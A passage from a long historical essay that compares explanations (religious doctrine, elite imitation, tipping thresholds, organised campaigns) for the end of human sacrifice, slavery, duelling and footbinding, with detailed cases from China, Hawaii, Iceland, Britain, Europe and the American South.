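According to Brewminate, a popular history site, the Tang and Song courts largely abandoned the practice, but forms of it returned under the Liao, Yuan, early Ming and early Qing. In Chinese chronicles, the widow of the first Liao emperor, who died in 926, sent troublesome officials to join him in the tomb. When one of them replied that nobody had been closer to the emperor than she had, she cut off her own hand and had it buried in her place. The story closely fits the social control hypothesis, though a chronicler may have invented it.

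The Chinese prohibition may not yet have reached the Liao, Yuan and Qing rulers, who came from peoples beyond China's northern frontier, but the Ming was a Chinese dynasty that governed through officials trained in the Confucian classics. More than thirty palace women died for the funeral of the Yongle Emperor in 1424. According to mingtombs.eu, eunuchs executed some of the early Ming consorts, and others hanged themselves with silk scarves or took poison. The court rewarded the women's families and praised the women for their loyalty, a Confucian virtue, so it could excuse the killing by appealing to the same tradition that condemned it. Confucian teachers could argue against the practice, but they had no congregation that could punish an emperor. The Ming custom ended when the Tianshun Emperor, dying in 1464, ordered that nobody should follow him in death. The Manchus who founded the Qing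 brought it back, and the Kangxi Emperor banned it in 1673.

In Hawaii, the rulers abolished the religion itself. Human sacrifice was a royal privilege. In material released with their study through the science news service idw, Watts and colleagues quote the anthropologist Valerio Valeri, who thought the right to consecrate human victims, more than any title, set the king apart from other nobles. King Kamehameha, who had united the islands with the help of foreign guns, died in May 1819. That November his son Liholiho ate with women at a public feast, which the *kapu*, the system of sacred taboos, forbade. He then ordered the temples and their images destroyed. His mother had urged him on, as had Kaʻahumanu, Kamehameha's favourite widow, and the high priest took his side. A cousin who fought for the old gods died in battle in December. The first Protestant missionaries arrived from New England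 the following spring.

Hawaiians had watched foreign sailors break the taboos for forty years without harm from the gods. Women of high rank had much to gain from ending the taboos, which barred them from eating with men and from eating many foods. The dynasty also had muskets and cannon, so it no longer depended on the temples to control other chiefs. Watts and colleagues suggest in their notes that more formal methods of control eventually replaced sacrifice. Hawaii fits this explanation well, because the chiefs kept their rank even after losing their altars.

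Christianity already had some presence in the region. Tahiti's king had broken with his own gods, and in August 1819 the chaplain of a French ship baptised Kalanimoku, the Hawaiian kingdom's chief minister. But Hawaii had no church to teach or enforce a new rule. The rulers of 1819 removed the reason for performing human sacrifice without declaring it wrong, and the moral prohibition came later with the missions.

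Iceland comes closest to the pattern the religious explanation predicts. Around 1000, Christians and pagans met at the island's assembly, close to civil war. According to *Kristni saga*, a thirteenth-century Christian history, the pagans resolved to sacrifice two men from each quarter of the country. The Christians replied that pagans always gave their gods the worst men, and promised to dedicate two of their own best men from each quarter to Christ, whom they would serve by living well. Archaeologists have found little evidence that Icelanders sacrificed people at all, so the story may be a pious invention.

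An earlier and soberer history, which the priest Ari Thorgilsson wrote around 1130, describes the settlement. Both sides agreed to accept the ruling of the lawspeaker, Thorgeir, who was a pagan. He ruled that everyone must be baptised, but that people could still abandon unwanted infants and eat horsemeat. They could sacrifice in private, but faced three years of outlawry if witnesses caught them. Icelanders dropped these exceptions within a few years. The new prohibitions arrived with the faith, and neighbours and courts enforced them without a foreign garrison. However, the king of Norway applied some coercion by holding the sons of leading Icelanders hostage until the island converted.

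Slavery continued in Iceland after the country converted to Christianity. It died out gradually over the next century or so, and no law abolished it. In Sweden, where Christian kings had ruled for more than two centuries, a royal ordinance of 1335 freed children born to Christian parents in two provinces.

### A thousand years of religious slaveholding

Scandinavia's slaves are a small example of the main objection to the religious explanation, which is that Christians and Muslims lived with slavery for more than a thousand years. If doctrine decides what people condemn, both should have condemned it early. The New Testament tells slaves to obey their masters. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, preached that nobody could own a being made in God's image, but hardly anyone followed him, and churches and monasteries went on owning slaves. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of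 Portugal to enslave Muslims and pagans. No pope condemned the Atlantic slave trade in general terms until Gregory XVI did in 1839, three decades after Britain had banned its own trade. The Quakers and evangelicals who campaigned for that ban read the same Bible as the clergymen who defended the planters.

Religion changed who could be enslaved. Christians in medieval Europe gradually stopped enslaving one another, and Islamic law forbade the enslavement of free Muslims. The Ethiopian edict on the slave trade similarly punished the sale of Christians with death. These rules protected believers, but slavers took other people instead. The English word "slave" comes from "Slav", because traders took so many captives from the pagan peoples of eastern Europe.

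Defenders of the religious explanation can reply that believers reinterpret their scriptures, and that a new reading can spread through a faith as the old one did. Islam is the hardest test of this reply. The Quran takes slavery for granted and regulates it, but also praises those who free slaves. Later jurists allowed only two sources of new slaves, birth to a slave mother and capture in a lawful holy war. Raiders routinely ignored the second limit, which gave reformers a legal argument against slavery. In 1846 Ahmad Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery on the grounds that owners mistreated their slaves and that many slaves had probably been free Muslims when raiders seized them. He could make this case without calling God's law unjust, because he was arguing that his subjects were breaking it. Leading jurists from both of the country's legal schools supported him.

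William Gervase Clarence-Smith, in *Islam and the Abolition of Slavery* (2006), collects many such arguments and concludes that the Sunni consensus in favour of slavery was always fragile. The Mughal emperor Akbar forbade his soldiers to enslave the families of defeated enemies in 1562, long before any European government pressed a Muslim ruler to abolish slavery. In the 1870s the Indian reformer Sayyid Ahmad Khan went further than Ahmad Bey. He argued that a verse telling Muslims to release prisoners of war, either freely or for ransom, had ended all new enslavement in the Prophet's lifetime. Clarence-Smith accepts that Western pressure mattered a great deal, but he argues that it cannot explain why Muslims came to regard abolition as right, because that depended on finding grounds for it within Islam.

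Bernard Lewis was less hopeful in *Race and Slavery in the Middle East* (1990). He argued that, for a pious Muslim, forbidding what God permits is almost as serious as permitting what God forbids, so the impulse to abolish slavery had to come largely from Europe. The timing mostly supports Lewis. Britain's consul had been urging Ahmad Bey to act. When word reached Mecca in 1855 that the Ottoman government planned to restrict the slave trade, a leading scholar there declared the policy contrary to holy law, and a revolt followed. The Ottomans, also under British pressure, banned the African trade in 1857 but exempted the province containing Mecca. Saudi Arabia kept slavery legal until 1962. Many of the boldest reformers Clarence-Smith describes were also on the margins of religious authority, and Sayyid Ahmad Khan's critics called him an unbeliever.

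Lewis explains the laws better, but Clarence-Smith better explains how belief changed afterwards. In most Muslim countries the law changed first, often because of foreigners, and religious opinion followed over several generations. Without the change in religious opinion, abolition would have remained a foreign imposition that a devout government might reverse. Islamic State tried to reverse it in 2014, when it enslaved thousands of Yazidis, mostly women and children, in northern Iraq and cited classical law in its defence. More than 120 Muslim scholars replied in an open letter that Islam forbids reintroducing slavery and that a universal consensus had abolished it, though few jurists in 1800 would have recognised any such consensus.

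## Prohibitions spread by imitation of elites

Christian churches condemned duelling almost from the start. In 1563 the Council of Trent excommunicated duellists, their seconds and their spectators, and denied Christian burial to anyone who died fighting. Gentlemen still went on duelling for another three centuries. They had learned the custom by copying people they admired. The duel of honour took shape in Italy and flourished among French nobles, and the English and Germans then adopted it as a French fashion (Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei, *Dueling for Honor and Identity Economics*, 2013).

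If imitation spread duelling, it might also explain how duelling ended. Once the most respected men refuse to fight, others can refuse without disgrace. On this view, laws and arguments matter mainly because they influence the few people whom everyone else copies.

### Why reasonable men fought

Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, thought duelling was wrong, and his eldest son had died in a duel in 1801. In July 1804, before Vice President Aaron Burr killed him in a duel, Hamilton wrote down his religious and moral objections and explained why he would fight anyway. He expected further crises in public life and believed that his power to do good in them depended on "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular."

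British officers were under similar pressure. If one declined a challenge, the others stopped speaking to him except on duty. In London, Lord Camelford rejected several attempts to reconcile him with a Captain Best. According to *The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002), Camelford believed that Best was the finest shot in England and feared that any concession to him would therefore look like cowardice.

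Duelling was therefore a convention, a practice that each person follows because the others do and would suffer for abandoning alone. A gentleman who thought duelling wicked, and suspected that his friends agreed, could still be right to expect disgrace if he alone refused.

This explains why a man fought, but not why his friends would have shunned him for refusing. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, suggest that duels revealed who had social capital, which people could not otherwise see. By this they mean the connections and good name a man had spent years building up. Kings and ministers filled public offices through patronage, and a patron could not easily check what a distant official was doing. He needed men with social capital because they had a lot to lose if they cheated him.

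Suppose a man values his life at L and his place in society at S, and a duel kills him with probability p. He will fight if S is greater than p times L. One estimate for American duels puts p at 1 in 14, so a man would fight only if his place in society was worth more to him than a fourteenth of his life. Someone who planned to take a few bribes and disappear would decline, and patrons would then know to avoid him. A duel fails as a test of trustworthiness if it is so deadly that even trustworthy men refuse, or so safe that anyone will accept. The cause of the quarrel hardly matters, which would explain why so many quarrels were trivial. *Duelling in the Army* (Jones, 1954) describes how a naval captain killed an army colonel in 1803 after their dogs fought in Hyde Park.

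Allen and Reed's theory also predicts that duelling should end once governments appoint officials on merit, because patrons then have no use for the test. The dates fit badly. English duelling was over by about 1850, but Britain did not open most of its civil service to competitive examination until 1870, and it sold army commissions until 1871. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei point out the opposite problem in France and Germany, which had professional bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century but still had many duels. Allen and Reed could claim a looser fit because British patronage had been shrinking since the 1780s, but a slow decline in patronage does not explain a sudden end to duelling well.

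The American evidence also counts against the theory. Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023), in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor*, identified 56 US senators who took part in at least one affair of honour, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated duelling. They found no case in which a duel led to a patronage post. They think the threat of a duel discouraged politicians, lawyers and editors from attacking one another's character. In their newspaper sample, just over a third of the duels with a known cause arose from politics and about 6 percent from money. Newspapers probably reported politicians' duels more often than other people's, so the true share for politics may be lower. But the theory does explain why American gentlemen preferred pistols that were inaccurate even by the standards of the time. Only three of the 56 senators died duelling.

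### Why the bans failed

Kings had their own reasons to suppress duelling, which killed their officers and let nobles settle disputes outside the royal courts. In 1627 Cardinal Richelieu had the count of Montmorency-Bouteville beheaded for defying a royal edict by duelling in the middle of Paris. Such punishments were rare because the men who enforced the law usually belonged to the same class as the duellists and shared their code. In the Hyde Park case, the judge told the jury to convict the captain of manslaughter if they would not convict him of murder, but they acquitted him. Jones contrasts this with the case of Major Alexander Campbell, who was hanged for shooting a fellow officer in 1807. Campbell had fought without seconds, so nobody could testify that the fight was fair.

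Lord Howick, a former secretary at war, thought the law on duelling was too harsh to work. In a March 1844 debate recorded in Hansard, he argued that people regarded killing a man in a duel as a great crime but a different one from deliberate murder, so nine times out of ten they would not apply the penalty. He wanted a milder punishment that courts would impose every time.

Howick also accused the army of punishing officers for obeying the law. Under the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, an officer could be dismissed for sending a challenge, and refusing one carried no disgrace. Yet courts-martial could convict an officer of conduct unbecoming a gentleman if he put up with an insult. Sir Henry Hardinge, the secretary at war, denied that anyone had lost his commission for refusing to fight, but the cases he read out did little to support his denial. In April 1843 a court-martial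 had dismissed an officer for letting another man call him a liar and a scoundrel. Hardinge explained that the officer should have demanded an inquiry and had not dared to. He conceded that an officer slow to resent an insult might find life in his regiment so unpleasant that he had to leave.

A duellist would thus probably escape the severe legal penalty for fighting, but a man who refused a duel would almost certainly suffer a social penalty. The legal danger may even have made fighting more prestigious, since it gave a man one more risk to defy.

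Some laws gave gentlemen an honourable excuse to refuse a duel. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei discuss the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's suggestion that barring duellists from public office could work better than hanging them, because a gentleman could then decline a challenge by saying that his first duty was to serve his country. Kentucky adopted such a rule, and as of March 2023 its officials still had to swear that they had never fought a duel with deadly weapons, sent or accepted a challenge, or acted as a second. Kentuckians kept duelling for some time after the oath came in, so the excuse was not enough by itself to end the practice.

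### The end of duelling in England

English duels became much less deadly long before duelling ended. Shoemaker, who studied duels around London between 1660 and 1800, finds that more than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died. When pistols replaced swords in the later eighteenth century, the risk fell to roughly a third of that. Gunsmiths were making pistols more accurate, but duellists adopted rules that made hits less likely. They considered it bad form to take careful aim or to practise beforehand, and they often fired together at a signal, such as the drop of a handkerchief. The seconds, who had often joined in the fighting in the seventeenth century, now tried to reconcile the two men and usually stopped the duel after one or two shots.

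Shoemaker thinks these milder rules may have helped the custom survive, since gentlemen could now prove their courage at less risk. But fewer people admired them for it. Duellists moved from the city's squares to heaths and fields at dawn, partly because ordinary Londoners kept trying to stop them. When two Americans met in Hyde Park early one summer morning, bathers ran over from the Serpentine, but one of the Americans was shot before they arrived.

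In 1840 the Earl of Cardigan, a cavalry commander whom the press already hated, wounded a former officer of his regiment in a duel. His trial collapsed because the prosecution had not proved that the wounded man was the person whose full name appeared in the indictment. Newspapers attacked the government for keeping Cardigan in the army, and many readers concluded that the law did not apply to aristocrats.

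A more damaging case followed on July 1, 1843. Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett, who had just come home from the war in China, fought a duel with Lieutenant Alexander Munro in a field near Camden Town. The two men had married sisters, and they had argued about family property the night before. The Spectator reported that a policeman found Fawcett on the ground, shot through the chest, and asked what was the matter. "What is that to you—it is an accident," Fawcett replied. A waiter at the nearest tavern refused to let him in, and Fawcett died two days later.

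The government refused Fawcett's widow a pension because of how he had died, and it removed Munro from his post when he failed to return and face the charge. Captain Bernal, a member of Parliament, said in a debate recorded in Hansard that he had searched for a precedent for the refusal and found none. Hansard also records that Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, told the Commons that the law needed no change and that "the influence of civilisation" was already reducing the number of duels. Peel himself had set out to fight a duel in 1815. The Spectator's *A Law Impossible to Obey* mocked his ministers for trying to "discourage" duelling without claiming to abolish it.

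Discouragement worked well. Under the army's new rules of April 1844, an officer could lose his commission for fighting a duel, promoting one or failing to do his best to prevent one. The revised Articles of War also declared that honourable men should apologise for wrongs and accept apologies. The pension rule gave married officers a way to refuse duels without sounding cowardly, because a man who died duelling would now leave his wife in poverty. Shoemaker quotes the historian Antony Simpson, who thought men took this chance so quickly because many had long disliked duelling without acting on it.

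Newspapers also discouraged duelling by ridiculing duellists who missed each other. The duel lost some of its exclusiveness too, as men outside the old elite took it up. Charles Mirfin, a former linen draper, died in a duel on Wimbledon Common in 1838, and Munro had joined the army as a private soldier. Some Victorians probably exaggerated this change when they claimed that the aristocracy gave up duelling once shop assistants had adopted it. Shoemaker finds that the great majority of London duellists in the eighteenth century were still nobles, gentry or military men, so any loss of exclusiveness came late.

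The older code also persisted after the duels stopped. In 1862, eighteen years after the army's new rules, Captain Arthur Robertson faced a court-martial after he failed to challenge a man in time for publicly threatening to horsewhip him. His fellow officers had tried to drive him out of the regiment. Robertson kept his commission, and most of the press took his side, but several newspapers wondered how a gentleman was now supposed to answer an insult.

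### France, Germany and the American South

Britain was the world's richest and most powerful country when its gentlemen stopped duelling, but the French and the Germans kept duelling. French politicians and journalists fought hundreds of duels in the late nineteenth century, usually with swords and rarely to the death. Georges Clemenceau, later prime minister, fought about a dozen.

German duels were fewer but deadlier, and the army demanded them. Kaiser Wilhelm I told his officers in 1874 that he would tolerate neither a man who wantonly insulted a comrade nor one who did not know how to defend his own honour. The sociologist Max Weber observed that the state legally required its officers to duel while its criminal code forbade it. Middle-class Germans who wanted social standing sought commissions as reserve officers, which bound them to the same code of honour.

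In France and Germany the middle classes took up the duel and it flourished, which is a problem for the theory that duelling died out in England because it lost its exclusiveness. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei argue that the duel had a different social meaning in each country, and that duelling could raise a professional's standing in France or Germany but not in England. This is plausible, but they infer these meanings partly from how long duelling lasted in each country, which is what the meanings are supposed to explain.

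Opponents of duelling on the Continent tried to change the code by starting with elites. In 1900 the Austrian army stripped the young Marquis Tacoli of his rank for refusing a duel on religious grounds, and dismissed Count Ledóchowski, an officer who had supported him. Alfonso de Bourbon, a Spanish prince living in Austria, responded by organising anti-duelling leagues. He recruited aristocrats, politicians and professors, who declared publicly that they would not fight, and he urged governments to set up courts of honour to settle insults peacefully. The leagues spread to several countries and held an international congress in Budapest in 1908. They made refusal more respectable, but armies still expected officers to duel when the First World War began. Duelling never recovered from the war. By its end, millions of men had proved their courage at the front, and the German and Austrian officer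 corps had lost the monarchs whose honour they served.

In the United States, Hamilton's death set off a campaign that nearly eliminated duelling in the northern states, but Southerners continued to duel until the Civil War. Ahn and colleagues count at least five duels involving senators in every decade from 1800 to 1860 and none in the 1860s.

One explanation is that Southerners had weaker courts and so had to defend their own reputations. Jensen and Ramey (2020) tested a version of this idea in *Going postal*, using data on duels across the American states in the nineteenth century. They used the spread of federal post offices to measure state capacity, the government's ability to do its work. Places with denser post office networks had fewer duels, and the relationship was strong and consistent.

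However, post offices are an indirect measure of courts, and they also brought newspapers, trade and outside opinion, any of which might have turned people against duelling. The result also does not carry over easily to Europe. Imperial Germany had efficient courts, police and postal services, but its officers duelled until 1914. A capable state can offer people an alternative to fighting, but they will not use it if their peers despise them for going to court.

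### Was honour redirected?

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that honour was central to the end of duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade. Appiah points out that people knew the main arguments against each practice long before they gave it up. Francis Bacon attacked duelling in 1614, and Christians had always known that it broke the sixth commandment. On Appiah's account, the practices ended because the conduct that earned respect changed. Gentlemen had fought duels to keep the respect of their equals, but they began to lose respect by fighting as newspapers exposed their quarrels to a wide public that laughed at them. Men wanted honour as much as before, but that desire now discouraged them from duelling. By 1852 John Henry Newman could define a gentleman as someone who never inflicts pain.

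Appiah's best evidence is the timing of duelling's decline. No new argument against duelling appeared in the 1840s, and the revised Articles of War changed the definition of honourable conduct as well as the penalties. His theory also explains why centuries of sermons failed, since preachers called duelling sinful when duellists were concerned with their honour.

Redirecting honour may not be different from winning an argument. Shoemaker shows that critics from Bacon onwards had called the duellist's honour "false" and contrasted it with a true honour based on virtue. This moral argument may have taken two centuries to persuade enough people. Shoemaker also finds that many eighteenth-century gentlemen came to treat honour as a matter of private conscience and cared less about displaying it. For them, honour in Appiah's sense had weakened and did not need to be redirected. The Robertson case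 raises a further difficulty. In 1862 part of the officer corps still held the old view of honour although nobody was duelling any more, so perhaps the practice can stop before the code of honour changes.

Appiah's account also doesn't explain why ridicule helped end duelling in London in the 1840s but not in Paris, where satirists had mocked duels for decades. Honour is a better explanation of why duelling persisted than of when it ended.

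### How one person can halt a change

A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why the timing is so hard to predict. Suppose 100 gentlemen all duel, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must give up duelling before he will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one man at each. The man at 0 stops without waiting for anyone. The man at 1 then stops because one other man has. That makes two, which is enough for the man at 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

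If the second man's threshold is raised from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first man still stops duelling, but the next-lowest threshold is now 2, so nobody follows him. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey would find almost no difference between the two groups, even though duelling dies out in only one of them.

Suppose, in the same model, that the first man to stop is a duke and the others count him as two people. The two men with a threshold of 2 then stop, which brings the count to four, and the whole group again ends up stopping. (Campaigners against dangerous AI hope that leading scientists will likewise count for more than their numbers.) But if the duke keeps fighting, others may give his example double weight as a reason to fight, as German officers did with their emperor's.

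A rule can restart a stalled change by lowering a few thresholds. The British pension rule plausibly did this for officers with families. That would explain why such a small penalty had an effect that the death penalty never had. Howick told the Commons that every man privately felt that duelling was wrong. If he was even partly right, many thresholds were already low in 1844.

Nobody can observe thresholds before a change happens, so the model is easy to fit afterward, as is Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third figure. The model also assumes that each man knows how many others have stopped. Researchers have since tested tipping points in laboratory groups, where they can control these conditions.

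A group in which nobody will go first can still change if enough of its members agree to stop together. If all 100 men have a threshold of 20, none will stop alone. But if 21 of them promise to stop on the same day, each of the 21 sees 20 others stopping, and the remaining 79 then follow.

### Footbinding and the pledge societies

Chinese opponents of footbinding made promises of this kind. For centuries, mothers bound their daughters' feet from about the age of six, bending the toes under the sole and often breaking the arch, so that the feet stayed a few inches long. The custom began among the elite around the tenth century and spread to lower classes until most Han Chinese families in many regions followed it.

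The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that footbinding persisted because of marriage. Families took bound feet as a sign of chastity and good upbringing, and parents who hoped to marry a daughter into a higher-status family copied what those families did. Once nearly everyone did it, a girl with natural feet had poor marriage prospects, so even parents who hated the custom bound their daughters' feet. Mackie treats footbinding as a convention, like driving on one side of the road, that people can abandon quickly but only if they do so together.

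Persuading parents that footbinding was cruel therefore achieved little by itself, since most mothers knew from their own experience how much it hurt. Reformers needed to ensure that girls with unbound feet could find husbands. In the 1870s John MacGowan, a British missionary, founded a society in the port of Xiamen whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet. Later societies added a pledge that members' sons would not marry women with bound feet. Members' children could then marry one another, and each family that joined made it safer for the next to do so. The reformer Kang Youwei and other scholars organised similar societies in the 1880s and 1890s, and in 1898 Kang told the emperor that footbinding made foreigners laugh at China. Appiah takes this as evidence that the custom had come to be seen as damaging to national honour.

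The speed of the change supports Mackie's account. Footbinding was some nine centuries old, but it disappeared from Ding county, in northern China, in about a generation. When the American sociologist Sidney Gamble's team surveyed families there in 1929, almost all the women over forty had bound feet, compared with about a fifth of those aged fifteen to nineteen and no girls under ten.

Imitation of the people at the top does not explain footbinding well. The Manchus, who conquered China in the 1640s and ruled it until 1912, did not bind their daughters' feet. They tried to ban the practice among the Chinese in the seventeenth century and gave up. Manchu families were the most powerful in the empire for more than two hundred years, but most Chinese families did not copy them. They took their standards from the Chinese gentry, whose families their daughters might marry into, and bound feet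 also distinguished them from their conquerors.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates doubt that marriage was the main reason for footbinding. For *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), they drew on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women in villages across several provinces about the work they had done as girls. Those who had done spinning, weaving and other handwork were more likely to have had bound feet. Bossen and Gates argue that binding made a lively child sit still for long hours of this work, which earned money for the family. When cheap factory yarn and cloth destroyed the market for home spinning, mothers no longer gained anything by binding, and the custom died out at different times in different places as the factory goods arrived. On this account, the pledge societies were mostly urban, and their message hardly reached the villages where most Chinese people lived.

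An earlier study by Bossen, Gates and two colleagues found evidence against the marriage theory. Among 7,314 rural women, those with bound feet were in most places no more likely than other women to marry into a wealthier family.

This result is evidence against the popular belief that bound feet helped a girl marry up, but it is weaker evidence against Mackie's view that footbinding was a convention. Following a convention gives a girl no advantage where everyone else follows it too. It only spares her the penalty for being different, and that penalty would have faded as more families stopped. Most of these women grew up in the early twentieth century, when the custom was already collapsing in many places. Binding could also have led to handwork, since families would naturally have given seated work to a girl who could not walk far.

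Bossen and Gates still have the better explanation for the villages, where factory yarn reached far more families than any pledge did. Their theory works less well for the gentry, who made most of the early pledges and had bound their daughters' feet without needing the income from spinning. Mackie's account fits the gentry best. It also explains why a family that no longer profited from binding might still hesitate to stop before its neighbours.

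## Prohibitions won by campaigners

The anti-footbinding societies existed because a few people, such as John MacGowan and Kang Youwei, recruited families to join them. On the campaigners' account of moral change, most prohibitions start this way. Many people may feel uneasy about a practice for centuries, but it continues until someone collects evidence against it, gives uneasy people something to do and gets a legislature to vote. If this account is right, public condemnation should grow soon after a campaign begins, and the law should follow. Countries with similar moral ideas but no campaign should keep the practice longer. The British campaign against slavery between 1787 and 1838 fits these expectations better than any other case.

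### The campaign against the slave trade

British Quakers, who had already turned against slaveholding among themselves, sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, describe a friendly response that brought no result. One peer said that the aim did the Quakers credit but was impossible, since almost every nation in Europe had come to need the trade. A committee of six Quakers then spent three years lobbying members of Parliament and sending pamphlets to clergymen, bankers and headmasters, with little effect.

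Most Britons belonged to the Church of England and regarded Quakers as outsiders, so the Quakers recruited Anglicans to speak against the slave trade. One was Thomas Clarkson, a divinity student who had entered a Cambridge essay contest on the lawfulness of slavery only because he wanted to win. What he learned disturbed him so much that he decided someone had to stop the trade. In 1787 he helped found the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine of its twelve founders were Quakers, and Quakers around the country distributed its literature.

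Granville Sharp, the society's chairman, wanted to attack slavery itself. The others chose to attack the slave trade instead because Parliament clearly had power over shipping, whereas abolishing slavery would override colonial legislatures and take away what the law treated as property. They also expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would treat their slaves better, and that slavery would gradually die out.

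Clarkson toured the slave ports for evidence. He collected shackles and a device for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. He also used crew lists to show that about a fifth of the sailors on slave ships died, which undermined the claim that the trade trained seamen for the navy. The society's most famous image was a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with captives packed in rows. Its 1789 version showed 482 people, fewer than the ship had carried, so slavers could hardly call it exaggerated. Anthis and Anthis report that 7,000 posters of it went up in homes and pubs.

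Public interest grew quickly. The *Gentleman's Magazine* did not mention slavery in 1787 and mentioned it 68 times in 1788. In Manchester, which sold cloth to the slavers, about one person in five signed a petition against the slave trade. Petitions about the trade outnumbered those on every other subject in 1788, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 of them, with about 390,000 signatures. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 and toured the country speaking about it. Tens of thousands of Britons heard or read his account of slavery.

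Campaigners also organised a boycott of West Indian sugar after the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in April 1791. A pamphlet by William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one African from slavery or death by giving it up for 21 months. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott. It gave women, who could rarely sign petitions, a way to take part in the campaign. The boycott's commercial effect is hard to judge, because a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the world's largest sugar producer, was pushing up prices at the same time.

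### Defeat and a change of tactics

Public support did not produce a law for another fifteen years. In April 1792 the Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure by holding its own hearings. Britain went to war with revolutionary France the next year, and opponents linked mass petitions to French radicalism. In 1796 an abolition bill failed by 74 votes to 70 while several of its supporters were at the opera. The society stopped meeting in 1797 and did not resume until 1804.

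Much of the British slave trade supplied foreign colonies and colonies that Britain had captured and might have to return. James Stephen, a maritime lawyer, got around the opposition by proposing to ban that part of the trade as a war measure, because it strengthened Britain's enemies and competitors. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, kept quiet during the debates so that nobody would see the bill as his. The bill passed in 1806 and ended perhaps two-thirds of the British trade.

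Lord Grenville, the new prime minister, introduced a bill for a general ban on the slave trade in the Lords first, where earlier bills had failed. It passed there by about three to one, and the Commons approved it by 283 votes to 16 in February 1807. The union with Ireland in 1801 had added a hundred members to the Commons, most of whom had no ties to the West Indies.

Petitions and posters therefore don't fully explain the abolition of the slave trade. They made the trade disreputable within about five years, but the law passed during a lull in public campaigning, through parliamentary tactics and an appeal to wartime interests. Those tactics probably would not have worked in 1787, when hardly anyone in Parliament was looking for a way to end the trade.

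### Slave revolts and the end of slavery

The prediction that slavery would die out once the trade stopped was wrong. Planters did not improve conditions enough for the enslaved population to sustain itself, and they kept the people they already held in slavery. A new Anti-Slavery Society formed in 1823 to seek gradual emancipation. The next year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published a pamphlet demanding immediate emancipation, and women's societies took up her demand before the national leaders did.

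Enslaved people also pushed for change by rebelling, though their revolts did not always help the abolitionists. The Saint-Domingue revolt of 1791 hurt the British campaign at first, because planters blamed abolitionists for encouraging it. By 1804 the rebels had defeated French, Spanish and British armies and founded Haiti, so abolitionists could argue that bringing more captives to British islands was dangerous. A revolt in Barbados in 1816 set the cause back again.

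The revolt in Jamaica that began after Christmas 1831 helped the abolitionists. Up to 60,000 enslaved people took part, led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. They burned plantations but killed only about 14 white people, while the authorities executed more than 300 rebels. White mobs then destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels. Missionaries such as William Knibb returned to Britain and described all this to packed meetings and parliamentary committees. Their accounts outraged British churchgoers, who had funded the chapels.

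In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions against slavery with well over a million signatures, including a petition signed by 187,000 women. The Reform Act of 1832 had removed many of the seats that West Indian planters controlled. Parliament passed the Abolition Act in the summer of 1833. It paid slaveholders £20 million and made most freed people work for their former masters as unpaid "apprentices" for up to six years. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker corn merchant, went to the Caribbean to document floggings and other abuses under this system, and another wave of petitions helped end it on August 1, 1838.

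The revolts and the campaign depended on each other. Rumours about debates in London led many Caribbean rebels to believe that the king had already freed them and that their masters were hiding it. The Jamaican revolt showed British voters that slavery could continue only through further killing, and it influenced Parliament partly because a national organisation was ready to publicise it.

### Was organised abolition an accident?

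If campaigners were essential, we also need to explain why they appeared. Plenty of educated Britons disapproved of slavery by 1770, but almost none had done anything about it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American War of Independence turned this disapproval into action.

When American colonists complained that Parliament was enslaving them, British writers asked why slaveholders were lecturing anyone about liberty. Americans replied that British merchants had sold them the slaves. After Britain lost the war in 1783, many Britons wanted to show that their country still stood for liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to earn national moral credit. Brown calls this credit "moral capital" because people could also use it for other purposes. Wilberforce, for example, hoped that a humane cause would make evangelical religion respectable.

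American independence also weakened the defenders of slavery. About half of the slaves in Britain's empire had lived in the colonies that left. If Britain had kept those colonies, their planters could have joined West Indian planters in opposing abolition, and an attack on slavery would have threatened to split the empire.

Brown also argues that organised abolition could easily never have happened, according to the summary of an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Slavery existed in most large civilisations, and people sometimes questioned it, but only one lasting movement to abolish it ever arose. If such movements were inevitable, we would expect several to have started independently.

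This argument from rarity is weaker than it looks. Once Britain had a successful movement, it used its navy and treaties to spread the ban, so later movements elsewhere could no longer be independent. Earlier civilisations lacked cheap newspapers and elected legislatures that accepted petitions from ordinary people, so the absence of a campaign in ancient Rome is little evidence of how likely one was in eighteenth-century Britain.

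Other evidence suggests that opposition to slavery was growing before Britain lost America. Quakers in Philadelphia began disciplining members who traded in slaves in 1758. An English court ruled in 1772 that a master could not force James Somerset, an enslaved man, onto a ship bound for Jamaica, and a Scottish court freed Joseph Knight in 1778. Montesquieu and several Scottish philosophers had already attacked slavery in widely read books. Someone who thinks abolition was likely can argue that the war only affected its timing.

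The Netherlands is a problem for that view. It was rich, Protestant and commercial, with high literacy, a lively press and slave colonies, yet no mass movement against slavery arose there. The Dutch banned their slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and freed the slaves in their Caribbean colonies only in 1863. Antislavery opinion would probably have spread in Europe even without the American war. It was much less certain that a campaign would become strong enough to win over Britain, which had the largest navy, and without British power the prohibition would have spread far more slowly.

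### From one country to many

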